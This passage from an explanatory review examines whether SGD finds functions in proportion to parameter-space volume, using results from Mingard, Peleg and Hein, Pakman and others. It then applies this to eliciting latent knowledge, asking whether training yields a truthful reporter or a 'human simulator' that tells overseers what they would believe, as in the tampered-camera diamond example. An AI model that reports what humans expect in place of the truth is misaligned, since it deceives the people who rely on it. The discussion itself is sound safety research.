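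Mingard and colleagues also tried an LSTM, a type of network for sequences, on film reviews from the website IMDb, and a fully connected network on radar measurements of the ionosphere. For several experiments they report how much of each probability belongs to functions that both methods found:

| Data | Share of the Gaussian process draws | Share of the optimizer's runs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.96% | 97.70% |
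| Ionosphere | 43.1% | 99.8% |
| Film reviews | 54.1% | 77.0% |
| MNIST with 20% of training labels randomized | 99.3% | 24.3% |

The figures for film reviews come from only 2,200 training runs and 26,000 draws, so some functions are missing from one list only because the samples were small.

The result for MNIST with random labels is a more serious problem for this claim. SGD still found nearly all the functions with a large posterior, but three quarters of its runs ended at functions that the Gaussian process never produced. SGD's test error was 13.4%, against 5.8% for the Gaussian process. With random labels, the posterior no longer concentrates on a few simple functions. Mingard and colleagues conclude that SGD favors functions with larger volume only when the differences in volume are large enough to outweigh everything else that affects training. Human labels usually contain mistakes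 too, so tests on clean digits may make SGD and the Gaussian process look more alike than they would be on most real data.

The amount of data has a similar effect. With 1,000 training digits instead of 10,000, and an optimizer called Adagrad, only about 40% of the training runs ended in a function that was also drawn from the Gaussian process. The correlation tightened as the training set grew.

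### What the optimizer changes

The posterior depends on the architecture and the data, but not on the optimizer. If two optimizers give different function probabilities on the same task, at least one of them departs from the posterior. Mingard and colleagues compared four variants of SGD that adjust the step size separately for each parameter. These runs used the cross-entropy loss, which is more common for classification, and batches of 128 examples per step:

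| Optimizer | Average test error on MNIST |
|---|---|
| RMSprop | 1.02% |
| Adadelta | 1.23% |
| Adam | 2.20% |
| Adagrad | 2.63% |

The function probabilities for Adam, Adagrad, RMSprop and Adadelta all correlated well with the posterior, but the least accurate optimizer made more than twice as many mistakes as the most accurate. Adam and Adagrad had similar function probabilities, as did RMSprop and Adadelta.

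Batch size also matters. Adam's test error was 1.13% with batches of 32 and 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the step size at batch size 512 reduced the error to 2.14% and gave the most common functions nearly the same probabilities as with batches of 128. With squared-error loss, larger batches gave better results instead. Training with Adam for 64 more passes after the network had fit all the training data lowered the test error from 2.20% to about 1.7% and moved the function probabilities closer to the posterior.

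The "almost" in the paper's full title, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, refers to these effects. Mingard and colleagues call the posterior the "first order determinant" of what SGD finds and the optimizer's effects "second order differences". This is a reasonable answer to their question of why large networks do well on new data at all. Estimating a risk requires more precision. If a bad function's posterior probability is 10^−30, a tenfold change either way is irrelevant, but if it is 5%, a tenfold increase makes it 50%.

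### How far to trust the Gaussian process

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, object that these estimates rely on the strong assumption of infinite width, and that results based on it do not directly apply to practical networks. Unlike finite networks, infinitely wide networks of this kind also don't learn new internal features during training. The objection applies only to the estimates, since the SGD runs they were compared with used ordinary finite networks. If the infinite-width posterior were badly wrong for those networks, it would be surprising for it to predict their most common functions so well.

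With squared-error loss, the formula for the posterior of the infinitely wide network is exact if the labels are treated as numbers with a little noise. With cross-entropy loss, Mingard and colleagues also had to use expectation propagation, which replaces an intractable distribution with a normal one. This method underestimates the probabilities, so they multiplied its results by a constant to make them comparable with the training runs. The constant was 3.59 for MNIST, 97 for the ionosphere data and 115,000 for the film reviews. The absolute values in the last two cases are therefore weak evidence, though the ranking of functions may still be informative.

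A smaller experiment avoids both approximations. Mingard and colleagues drew ten billion random parameter settings for the network with 7 binary inputs that Valle Pérez and colleagues had used. They did real guess-and-check, keeping only the settings that correctly labelled a training set of 32 of the 128 possible inputs, and compared the resulting functions with those that SGD found. For all seven target functions they tried, the functions' probabilities under random sampling correlated with their probabilities under SGD and had similar orders of magnitude. With cross-entropy loss, SGD roughly doubled the probability of the most likely function.

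The same experiment also tested the approximations. Expectation propagation came close to the true posterior for the simplest targets but greatly underestimated it for more complex ones. The squared-error formula did reasonably well throughout. But all seven targets were fairly simple, because a random draw would almost never fit the training data of a complex one. The experiment shows that the agreement on MNIST is not just a product of infinite width, but it does not show what happens with complex functions.

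Gradient descent itself also has a Gaussian process formula, the neural tangent kernel, which describes infinitely wide networks trained in infinitely small steps. On MNIST, the functions it produced accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs, and it missed many functions that were fairly likely under both SGD and the posterior. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the infinitely small steps are responsible. If so, the noise and finite steps of ordinary training help SGD match the posterior.

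### Why training might follow volume

Mingard and colleagues offer a rough geometric reason. A function's volume is the size of the set of parameters that compute it. SGD's probability of finding the function depends on the size of a different set, the starting points from which training leads to it. If one function's volume is 10^20 times another's, training probably leads to it from far more starting points too. This isn't guaranteed, and the argument is no longer convincing when the volumes are similar, as with the random labels and the two-weight unit.

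A more exact argument comes from physics. Gradient descent with a little random noise added at each step, equally strong in all directions, eventually visits parameter settings with fixed probabilities that depend only on their loss. If the loss includes a suitable penalty for large weights, these probabilities are a Bayesian posterior. SGD is also noisy, because it estimates the slope from a small batch of examples. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calculates that for batches of size B from n examples, the variance of this noise is about (n − B)/(nB) times the variance between single examples, or about 1/32 of it for a batch of 32 from 10,000 digits. It also explains that SGD approaches a tempered posterior, in which the data count for more or less than in the ordinary one. This requires small steps, batches much smaller than the data set, and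 noise that changes only slowly from one parameter setting to the next.

Practical training may not meet these conditions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant step size can approximate Bayesian inference if we choose the step size and batch size appropriately, but it doesn't establish what happens when we choose them for speed or accuracy. In *Almost Bayesian* (2025), Hennick and De Baerdemacker model late training as diffusion through a porous material and find that SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior, corrected for which parameter values it can easily reach. The random kicks may also take impossibly long to spread the parameters over the whole space.

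Most of the experiments in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* stopped at the first pass without training errors, long before training would reach any such equilibrium. Mingard and colleagues therefore prefer a comparison with evolution. Random mutations tend to find RNA shapes roughly in proportion to how often random sequences produce them, because the search comes across the shapes that many sequences fold into before it reaches rarer ones. Training might find functions of large volume for the same reason, without reaching equilibrium, but this argument is an analogy rather than a derivation.

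### The strong version and its failure at small scales

The volume hypothesis can be a claim about individual parameter settings or about larger regions of parameter space. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, separate several versions. The strong one is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior over parameters. The probability density of ending at the parameters θ would then be proportional to

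ρ(θ) × e^(−L(θ)),

where ρ is the density of the initialization distribution and L is the loss. Two settings with the same initial density and the same loss would be equally likely results of training. The optimizer would only have to reduce the loss, and all preference for simple functions would come from the architecture.

Scherlis and Belrose think this version is probably false for real networks, and a small calculation shows why. Take a loss with its minimum at zero that rises steeply in one direction, x, and gently in another, y:

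L = ½(10x² + y²).

The numbers 10 and 1 are the curvatures. Gradient descent in very small steps moves each coordinate towards zero at a rate proportional to its curvature, so after time t it has multiplied x by e^(−10t) and y by e^(−t). If both coordinates start with a standard normal distribution, their standard deviations change as follows:

| | Steep direction | Flat direction | Flat divided by steep |
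|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient descent, t = 1 | 0.000045 | 0.37 | 8,100 |
| Gradient descent, t = 2 | 0.000000002 | 0.14 | 66 million |
| Bayesian posterior | 0.30 | 0.71 | 2.3 |

The posterior is somewhat narrower in the steep direction than in the flat one. Gradient descent converges exponentially faster in the steep direction, so the ratio of the flat width to the steep width keeps growing past the posterior's value. For any number of directions, with curvature matrix H, the covariance at time t is e^(−2Ht), which in general does not match the posterior's at any time.

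Noise of equal strength in all directions would fix this mismatch, because the parameters would eventually follow the posterior distribution. But SGD's noise is stronger in steep directions, so Scherlis and Belrose conclude that the mismatch remains.

### Weaker versions

The calculation concerns the distribution within a single low-loss region. If all the parameters there compute nearly the same function, it doesn't matter where in the region SGD ends. Scherlis and Belrose therefore consider a version they find more realistic, which applies only between separate regions. In this version, the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the volume of the neighborhood around it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that the relevant volume is the total across all regions whose models do equally well on new data, so each region can be small if there are many of them.

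This version applies only to the choice between separate regions, and that limit matters for safety. In the two-weight unit, all the weights that fit "(1,1) gives 1" form one connected half-plane, which contains both the safe pattern 111 and the dangerous 011. The rule therefore can't predict which of the two patterns training will find. The low-loss settings of a large network may well be connected in the same way, with good and bad models in different parts of one region.

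Scherlis and Belrose also endorse a version that applies to any two sets of parameters with low training loss, A and B, whether or not they are connected. They split the odds of ending in A and not in B into two terms:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [V(A) / V(B)] + log [D(A) / D(B)].

Here V is volume, and D is the average factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability density within the set. Before training, D is 1 everywhere, so the second term is zero. Under the strong version, that term would return to zero at the end of training for sets with equal loss. The weaker claim is only that the volume term stays larger than the density term.

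For the two-weight unit, let A be 111 and B be 011, which gives a volume ratio of 2. Gradient descent that stops at the first correct output leaves the probability of 111 at 1/4 but raises that of 011 from 1/8 to 3/8, so the density ratio is 1/3 and the odds are 2/3. The density ratio favors B by more than the volume ratio favors A, so even the weaker claim fails. The weaker claim holds fairly well among the common functions on MNIST, because their probabilities range over several orders of magnitude while the density ratios mostly stay within a factor of ten. Nobody has estimated either ratio for the truthful reporter and the human simulator. A tenfold optimizer effect would change little if their volumes differed by a factor of a million, but it could reverse the odds if they differed by a factor of three.

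The density term probably depends on the optimizer. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive optimizers such as Adam often do worse on new data because they partly undo the architecture's bias. Simple functions fill more of parameter space, but an optimizer that took equal steps in function space would not benefit from this. Adaptive methods partly resemble such an optimizer. The MNIST results give this idea little support. With squared-error loss, the adaptive optimizer Adagrad had a test error of 1.53%, slightly lower than plain SGD's 1.88%, though it also trained for longer.

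Scherlis and Belrose do not claim to have confirmed any version of the hypothesis. Pakman and colleagues say that later guess-and-check and density-of-states experiments on finite networks gave conflicting results.

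## The case that the training procedure adds a preference of its own

If SGD found each function with probability proportional to its volume, networks trained by SGD would on average do as well on new data as random networks that fit the same training examples. Researchers can test this without estimating any function's volume. A difference between the two averages would mean that SGD prefers some functions for reasons other than their volume. Equal averages would be weaker evidence that it has no such preference, because the two methods could make the same number of mistakes on different inputs.

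### Drawing networks until one fits

In 2023, Ping-yeh Chiang and co-authors made this comparison with guess-and-check on small image networks. They reported that random networks that made no errors on the training images did about as well on test images as networks trained by SGD, and concluded that SGD's own bias is a secondary effect.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and traced the agreement between SGD and guess-and-check to how Chiang and co-authors had initialized SGD, with every starting weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1998, and a training set of 16 MNIST images of 0s and 7s. From each method they collected 2,000 networks that labelled all 16 images correctly. With the uniform initialization, SGD scored 83.6% on test images and guess-and-check 82.8%.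 With Kaiming initialization, the usual practice of scaling the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD's score rose to 96.3%, while guess-and-check's hardly changed. The guess-and-check networks then made more than four times as many mistakes as the SGD networks.

Large starting weights produce large outputs, so once the network gets the training labels right, its cross-entropy loss is already close to zero and SGD practically stops. With smaller starting weights, the loss is still noticeable after the last training error has gone, so SGD continues and increases the margin, which is the distance between the training images and the boundary between the two classes. The scale of the starting weights doesn't affect guess-and-check, because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change which label the network gives.

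In the two-weight unit, continued training likewise led to 111, the pattern whose weights can put the boundary furthest from (1,1). But longer training doesn't always lead away from the posterior, as the results with Adam on MNIST showed.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random networks that already fitted the training images. SGD improved their test accuracy in almost all cases, and the results looked no different from those of ordinary training. SGD therefore moved from typical fitting networks to better ones that random draws rarely produce. Larger margins explain only part of this improvement. After a single pass through the data, SGD's networks had margins similar to those of random networks, but they still did better on test images than random networks with similar margins.

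A second disagreement concerned width. Chiang and co-authors had claimed that widening a network enlarges the volume of good solutions, based on a comparison of networks with the same loss. Scaling up the weights of a network that fits the data lowers its loss without changing any label, so they first divided each network's output by the product of the sizes of its weight matrices. Peleg and Hein object that this product is only loosely related to the function and changes with width. They instead divide by the steepest slope of the output at any training or test image, which gives a rough estimate of the margin. Among random networks with the same normalized loss, wider ones do better under Chiang and co-authors' normalization but worse under Peleg and Hein's.

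Plain test accuracy avoids the choice of measure. Extra width improved the test accuracy of networks trained with SGD but barely changed that of networks found by guess-and-check. This held for LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet (a network with shortcuts between layers), on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Extra layers made the guess-and-check networks worse, and the SGD networks worse or no better. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful when there is plenty of data.

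These results leave a large role for the architecture. Random networks that fit the training data scored 82.8% on a task where a coin toss would score 50%. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney and co-authors reproduced the findings of Chiang's group with a squared-error loss, but not with an "unbiased learner", a network designed without the usual preference for simple functions. Random networks that fit the data do well only if the architecture favours suitable functions, and in Peleg and Hein's experiments, networks trained with SGD did better.

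The main weakness is how little data the experiments use. A labeller that tosses a coin for each image gets all 16 labels right on average once in 65,536 attempts, and all 32 right once in 4.3 billion. The compute needed for guess-and-check also grows exponentially with the number of images, so Peleg and Hein stopped at 32 training images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10.

### Estimates from molecular simulation

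Physicists can estimate volumes too small to find by random draws. They use these methods to count the arrangements of a material's particles that have a given energy, and call the logarithm of that count the entropy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied the same methods to a small fully connected network that had to separate two spirals of points, with the network's parameters in place of the particles and its training loss in place of the energy. Among networks with no training errors or a very low loss, those with very high test accuracy filled most of the volume, and their accuracy increased with depth.

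Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, extended the approach to four kinds of task, including house prices, handwritten digits and the properties of polymers. At each level of training loss, they compared the test result with the largest volume to SGD's result at the same loss. The result with the largest volume was generally better. This was also true of a 10-layer ResNet with 43,604 parameters, trained on 2,500 photographs of deer and frogs.

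Their digit experiment used 250 training images and a network of only 362 parameters. At a training loss of about 0.04, networks with a test accuracy of about 76% took up the largest volume, while SGD reached 68%. To check the estimate, they let the parameters move like particles at a low temperature, with small random kicks. Test accuracy rose slowly towards 76%, even when they counted only moments with a training loss between 0.040 and 0.041.

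These results support the claim that good networks fill most of the low-loss region, but not the claim that SGD samples that region in proportion to volume, since SGD would then also have scored about 76%. SGD seems to have a preference of its own here too, but in this case the preference is harmful.

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, a follow-up by the same group, found a larger effect in grokking, where a network fits its training data early and does well on new data only much later. It compares training with cooling a liquid so fast that it turns to glass. The optimizer lowers the loss so quickly that the parameters get stuck at a fit that doesn't carry over to new data.

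The advantage of the typical network over the trained one shrank with width. On a spiral task with two hidden layers, it was clear at 30 units per layer and had disappeared at 1,000, where the network had more than a million parameters. These runs used Adam because SGD did much worse. We'd expect equal performance if training followed volume, so the wide network fits the volume hypothesis better than the narrow ones do, although Pakman and colleagues treat this result as an exception to the evidence for the hypothesis. The trend is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because extra width helped gradient training more than it helped random sampling, as Peleg and Hein had also found. Practical networks are much wider than these.

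### A random walk that counts networks

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the experiments disagreed because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 examples, while the molecular simulations had used hundreds or thousands. Pakman and colleagues therefore compared random sampling with gradient training on 30, 300 and 600 images, drawn equally from the ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST.

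Each weight in their networks was either +1 or −1, so a volume is simply a number of networks. The base model has 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings. The aim is to estimate g(A, Q), the number of these networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. A random walk that flips a few weights at a time would spend almost all its time at the most common pairs of accuracies. The Wang-Landau algorithm corrects for this:

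1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair of accuracies, and set a factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (usually three to nine here) and compute the two accuracies of the resulting network.
3. Move to this network with probability g(current pair) / g(new pair), or with certainty if the ratio is above 1. Otherwise stay put.
4. Multiply the estimate for the pair where the walk now stands by f, and add one visit to that pair's tally.
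5. Once all pairs have had roughly equal numbers of visits, clear the tallies, replace f by its square root and continue.

The walk visits common pairs more often at first, so their estimates grow and it becomes less likely to enter them. If the current pair has an estimate of e^5 and the new one e^7, the walk accepts the move with probability e^−2, or about 14%. The visits even out when each pair's estimate is proportional to its true number of networks, because the low chance of accepting a move to a common pair then exactly offsets how often the walk proposes one. The corrections become finer as f gets closer to 1. Pakman and colleagues stopped after taking the square root of f 17 times.

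They ran four or six walks at once, each over part of the range, and let neighbouring walks exchange networks. The longest run still took 645 hours, about 27 days. To save time, they covered only networks with at most five training errors and test accuracies in a window about ten percentage points wide around the most common value. The number of networks without training errors fell so steeply on either side of its peak that guess-and-check would almost certainly find one with close to the peak accuracy. They therefore used the accuracy at the peak as the score for random sampling.

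Gradient descent can't move a binary weight from −1 to +1 in small steps, so Pakman and colleagues trained networks with BinaryConnect, which adjusts continuous weights but computes the outputs with binary versions of them. They combined it with Adam and trained once with small batches (SGD) and once with the whole training set at every step (GD).

### How much of the gap more data closes

For the base model on MNIST, the test accuracies were:

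| Training images | Random sampling | SGD | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

They repeated this with a deeper network, which has a second convolutional layer, and a wider one, which has 128 hidden units instead of 64 and 151,862 weights in total. SGD's lead over random sampling, in percentage points, was:

| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
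|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

SGD and GD were both ahead in every case. SGD's lead shrank sharply between 30 and 300 images for all six combinations. Between 300 and 600 images, it shrank for three and grew slightly for the other three, but these increases may be noise because SGD's accuracy varied by several points between runs. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

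A lead in percentage points has to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy, so it also helps to compare the numbers of mistakes. With 30 MNIST images, the random base network made 1.7 times as many test errors as the one trained by GD, and with 600 images it made 2.2 times as many. Against SGD, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. Across the three networks and two training methods, the ratio fell in all six comparisons on Fashion-MNIST but rose in five of six on MNIST. By this measure, training and random sampling show no general sign of converging as the amount of data increases.

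The amount of data also can't be the whole explanation for the conflicting results. With 250 digits, Yang and colleagues found the typical network about eight points ahead of SGD, while with 300 digits, Pakman and colleagues found SGD ahead by between 6.5 and 14.9 points. The studies differed in several other ways that could matter. Yang and colleagues used a network with 362 continuous weights, while Pakman and colleagues used networks with at least 75,958 binary weights. Width may well contribute, since with 300 and 600 images, SGD's lead was larger for the wider network than for the base network on both data sets.

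Some of the findings about architecture also conflict. Random sampling did better with the wider network in five of six cases and equally well in the sixth, but Peleg and Hein found that width barely affected its results. Depth sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. With more data, randomly sampled networks that fit the data consistently differed less in test accuracy. Unusually bad networks therefore become rarer, at least when "bad" means inaccurate on ordinary test images.

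Where SGD led by 27 percentage points, its networks lay far outside the ten-point window, so we don't know what fraction of the fitting networks do as well. That fraction would be valuable for estimating risk. SGD may have favoured a group that fills a thousandth of the volume, or one that random sampling would never find in practice. Pakman and colleagues point out that these networks differ from the usual ones in having binary weights and moderate size.

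They also see the large volume of good networks as a result of simplicity bias rather than a separate explanation. The choice of new data affects how well a network does on them but not the network's volume.

### Why a random fitting network can do well at all

The experiments agree that random fitting networks do far better than chance. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that this must happen if a small enough network, the teacher, could have produced all the labels. The larger network that has to fit them is the student. Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn student computes the same function as the teacher. The core of the proof is short:

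1. Guess-and-check stops at the latest when it draws a copy of the teacher's function, which takes about 1/p draws. It therefore chooses from a list of about 1/p networks, all drawn without looking at the data.
2. A network that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits N random training examples with probability at most e^(−εN).
3. The expected number of such bad networks on the list that fit by luck is therefore at most about e^(−εN)/p. This becomes small once N is larger than −ln(p)/ε.

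The full theorem adds 3 ln(2/δ)/ε examples to keep the chance of failure below δ. The remaining step uses the redundancy of the parameters to show that p isn't too small. Take a network with one hidden layer, no biases, and weights that can each take Q values, including zero. A student copies the teacher if some of its hidden units have the teacher's weights and all its other hidden units have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those other units can be anything, because the units don't affect the output.

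Suppose the teacher has 5 hidden units, the student has 1,000, both take 100 inputs, and each weight can take 256 values. The student has 101,000 weights. To copy the teacher, 500 incoming weights and all 1,000 outgoing weights must have particular values, and the other 99,500 are free. So p is at least 256^−1,500, and −ln(p) is at most about 8,300. About 83,000 examples are then enough for a test error below 10%, whereas a bound based on all 101,000 weights would require 5.6 million.

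Beyond this point, the share of bad networks among all those that fit falls exponentially with the number of examples. With 100,000 examples in the same case, the bound of Buzaglo and colleagues implies that the share with a test error above 10% is less than 10^−120, except for unlucky training sets that are just as rare. This is not enough to replace a worst-case guarantee, because the bound covers errors only on inputs like those in training. If tampered scenes make up less than a tenth of such inputs, a human simulator that fails on all of them still has an error below 10%, so it isn't bad by the theorem's definition.

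The argument also assumes that the labels are correct and that weights take a limited number of values. Continuous weights are a problem because an outgoing weight then has zero probability of being exactly zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, get around this by switching off the extra units through their incoming weights and biases instead. If an extra ReLU unit has tiny incoming weights and a strongly negative bias, its input sum is always negative, so it always outputs zero and its outgoing weights can take any value. The copied weights can also vary slightly, as long as this barely changes the teacher's output. The error is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where W and D are the large network's width and depth, w and d are the small network's, and n is the number of examples.

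Madhow and Wang also allow wrong labels. For m corrupted labels, the bound becomes roughly W(wD + m)d/n. The proof adds to the teacher a small component that memorizes the wrong labels without affecting most other inputs. But if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound levels off at about W times that share. For a network 100 units wide and 1% wrong labels, the bound on the error is about 1, which rules out nothing. Madhow and Wang name the unrealistic learning rule as the main limitation of their work, since they study random networks that fit the data and not SGD.

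For language models, the need for a small teacher is probably the greater obstacle. Nobody has shown that a network much smaller than today's models could produce the text they learn from. If no such network exists, these theorems don't explain why the models do well.

### How width can defeat guess-and-check

In the example with 1,000 hidden units, most of the weights that needed particular values were there only because the student was wide. With a million hidden units, the same bound would require about 55 million examples. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that for some networks guess-and-check does fail as width grows, so the problem is not just a weak bound.

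They studied matrix factorization, a simplified setting that theorists often use in place of a full network. The task is to recover a table of numbers from fewer measurements than it has entries. The table is known to have low rank, which means its rows are combinations of a few basic rows. For example, if a two-by-two table has rank one, its top row is 1 and 2, and its bottom row starts with 2, the missing entry must be 4. The model represents the table as a product of several weight matrices, much like a network's layers. Guess-and-check draws these matrices at random until their product fits the measurements.

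As the matrices get wider, guess-and-check gets worse, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. In a product of two matrices, each entry is a sum with one term per hidden unit. With many units, the entries behave like independent, normally distributed numbers, so learning that three entries are 1, 2 and 2 provides no information about the fourth. Earlier work had proved, however, that gradient descent from small starting weights recovers low-rank tables under various choices of width and depth. Alexander and colleagues describe their result as the first formal proof that guess-and-check can be inferior to gradient descent.

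The theorem covers networks whose activation function is symmetric about zero, such as tanh, and networks with no activation function, but it doesn't cover ReLU networks. A ReLU unit's output is never negative, so entries in the same row of the product share a common component and remain correlated however wide the matrices are. In image networks, similar images also produce correlated outputs, so the label of one image carries information about others like it. The proof therefore shows that a network can need gradient descent, but not that wide image or language networks do.

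Depth has the opposite effect in networks without an activation function. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess-and-check improves with depth in these networks until its results are perfect. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than all others, which brings it close to rank one. Adding layers therefore makes random draws more likely to produce low-rank tables. Their experiments showed both effects, and gradient descent did well throughout. Peleg and Hein had found that depth makes image networks found by guess-and-check worse, so the effect of depth also depends on the task and the type of network.

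### What would settle the dispute for large networks

The existing experiments differ in width, amount of data, type of weights and quality of the optimizer at the same time. A more decisive experiment would vary these separately and retune the optimizer for each network. If training finds solutions in proportion to their volume in parameter space, the ratio between the errors of random and trained networks should approach 1 as data increase, at every width. If SGD has a lasting preference of its own, the ratio should settle at some other value or move further from 1 as networks get wider.

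No counting method reaches networks close to the size of a modern language model, but a drift test could work on larger networks than counting can because it needs only gradients. Researchers would take a network trained by SGD and continue with noisy steps that eventually visit parameters in proportion to their volume at a fixed training loss, as Yang and colleagues did with a 362-parameter network. If the network's behaviour on new inputs changes while the loss stays the same, SGD had not sampled parameters in proportion to volume, and the direction of the change shows how SGD was biased. No change would be harder to interpret, since the parameters of a large network might take far too long to move away from where SGD left them.

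Test accuracy is also too coarse a measure for the safety question, because a truthful reporter and a human simulator score equally well on easy scenes. A better test would use training examples that two rules fit equally well, and count how often SGD and guess-and-check each return a network that follows each rule on inputs where the rules give different answers. Researchers could do this now with a few dozen examples and a small network. The density-of-states method could extend the test to hundreds of examples if researchers recorded which rule each network on the walk follows instead of its test accuracy.

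## Whether the truthful reporter or the human simulator is simpler

The truthful reporter and the human simulator give the same answers on inputs like the training data, so tests on those inputs can't show which one training has found. A bias towards simple functions could determine which one training finds, but claims about which is simpler are based on arguments rather than measurements.

Most of these arguments come from Christiano and colleagues. They propose penalties that training could add to favour the truthful reporter, then look for a counterexample to each. Under their worst-case standard, a counterexample only has to be possible. To estimate how likely training is to find each reporter, we would also need to know how typical the counterexample is.

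### A dictionary or a second model of the world

Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by conditional probabilities. In the human's net, one variable might be the diamond's location, and the links might express that robbers take diamonds and that a working camera shows what is in front of it.

The truthful reporter needs a rule that finds the diamond among the predictor's variables. The human simulator needs the human's concepts, all the links between them, a procedure for drawing conclusions from a video, and a way to read the predicted video out of the predictor. It therefore contains a second model of the world, whereas the truthful reporter only translates between the predictor's model and the human's. If the rules for translating are shorter than the second model, a complexity penalty such as weight decay,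 which penalizes large weights, favours the truthful reporter. Training minimizes the sum of the errors and the penalty, and neither reporter makes errors on easy scenes, so only the penalty differs between them. The bias of random parameters towards simple functions would also favour the truthful reporter.

Narrower questions should increase the difference in complexity between the two reporters. If a separate reporter only has to say where the diamonds are, a truthful one has to translate just one concept. A simulator still needs most of the human's model, because what a person believes about the diamonds depends on what they believe about robbers, screens and cameras. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a narrow reporter we trust could help to train a general one, which would have to give answers consistent with the narrow reporter's.

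### When the dictionary outgrows the model

The human simulator's complexity depends on the human's model, so it doesn't grow with the predictor. Translating from the predictor's model to the human's gets more complex as the two models become more different, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit to this complexity. They imagine a reporter that has to say how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as solid bodies, translation needs a dictionary that defines a person in terms of solid bodies. A predictor that works with molecules, atoms or fields adds further layers of definitions, until the dictionary is longer than the whole human model.

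An example based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, makes this precise. The predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the total number of live cells in each large block of the grid. People explain what they see with a short list of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. The questions are about the probability that a certain object is at a certain place and time.

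The truthful reporter has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The simulator stores a description of how the objects behave, which grows more slowly. Suppose the human's model covers five objects and takes 5,000 bits. If each object fits on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, the reporter's dictionary of patterns needs at most 500 bits, and the truthful reporter is simpler. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, the dictionary can need up to 50,000 bits, which would make the simulator simpler.

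The example proves that translation can be more complex, but it assumes a predictor with no representation of objects. A predictor with limited computing power might save computation by tracking a glider as one object instead of five cells. The predictor would then already contain the pattern, and the reporter would only have to refer to it. Patterns with repeated parts also take fewer bits than the upper limit.

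Christiano and colleagues don't expect most mismatches to resemble those in physics. They worry more about predictors whose internal workings match no human concepts, and think translation might already be quite complex for existing networks. But they also think large language models may mostly use the same concepts as people. The length of the dictionary therefore depends on how the predictor works, and could differ between questions.

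The human simulator may also grow. If people use AI assistants to understand the scenes before they label them, the simulator has to reproduce the conclusions they reach with that help, so it has to contain more as the help improves.

### Penalizing slow answers

A penalty on computation time might favour the truthful reporter where a penalty on complexity doesn't, because a short program can take a long time to run. The human simulator has to find the best explanation of a video from scratch, even to answer one question, whereas the truthful reporter can use the inference the predictor has already done.

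A very large predictor also weakens this advantage. If it has 10^13 variables, the truthful reporter may have to look at many of them to answer even a simple question. But the simulator's work may also grow, because it has to do its best on hard inference problems. The truthful reporter can also skip more work as the predictor's inference improves.

The counterexample is a training set on which human inference is easy. If a person can work out what happened with a fixed amount of effort, so can the simulator, and translating from a large enough predictor takes longer than that. Adding hard problems at random doesn't help. Nobody can infer the content of an encrypted message without the key, for example, but neither can the predictor, so the truthful reporter has no advantage. To favour the truthful reporter, the training set would need cases where the predictor has found the answer, the labellers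 know it for certain, and working it out from the video would take enormous effort. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this counterexample than about the earlier ones, because they can't rule out that such a training set exists.

In an ordinary network, the architecture limits computation time. A reporter with ten layers can carry out only ten steps in sequence, whatever its parameters. If human inference takes more steps than that, an exact simulator has volume zero, like the pattern 001 in the two-weight unit. Shortcuts that approximate human judgment on the training scenes could still have a large volume.

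A related penalty applies to the total computation behind the variables that a reporter reads. The predictor computes the facts that explain the video before it computes the video itself. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips an hour later. The truthful reporter can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether the video will reveal the theft, so the penalty would favour the truthful reporter here.

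But a competent robber might tamper with the camera first, and steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. A reporter therefore finishes earlier than a truthful one if it says "yes" as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

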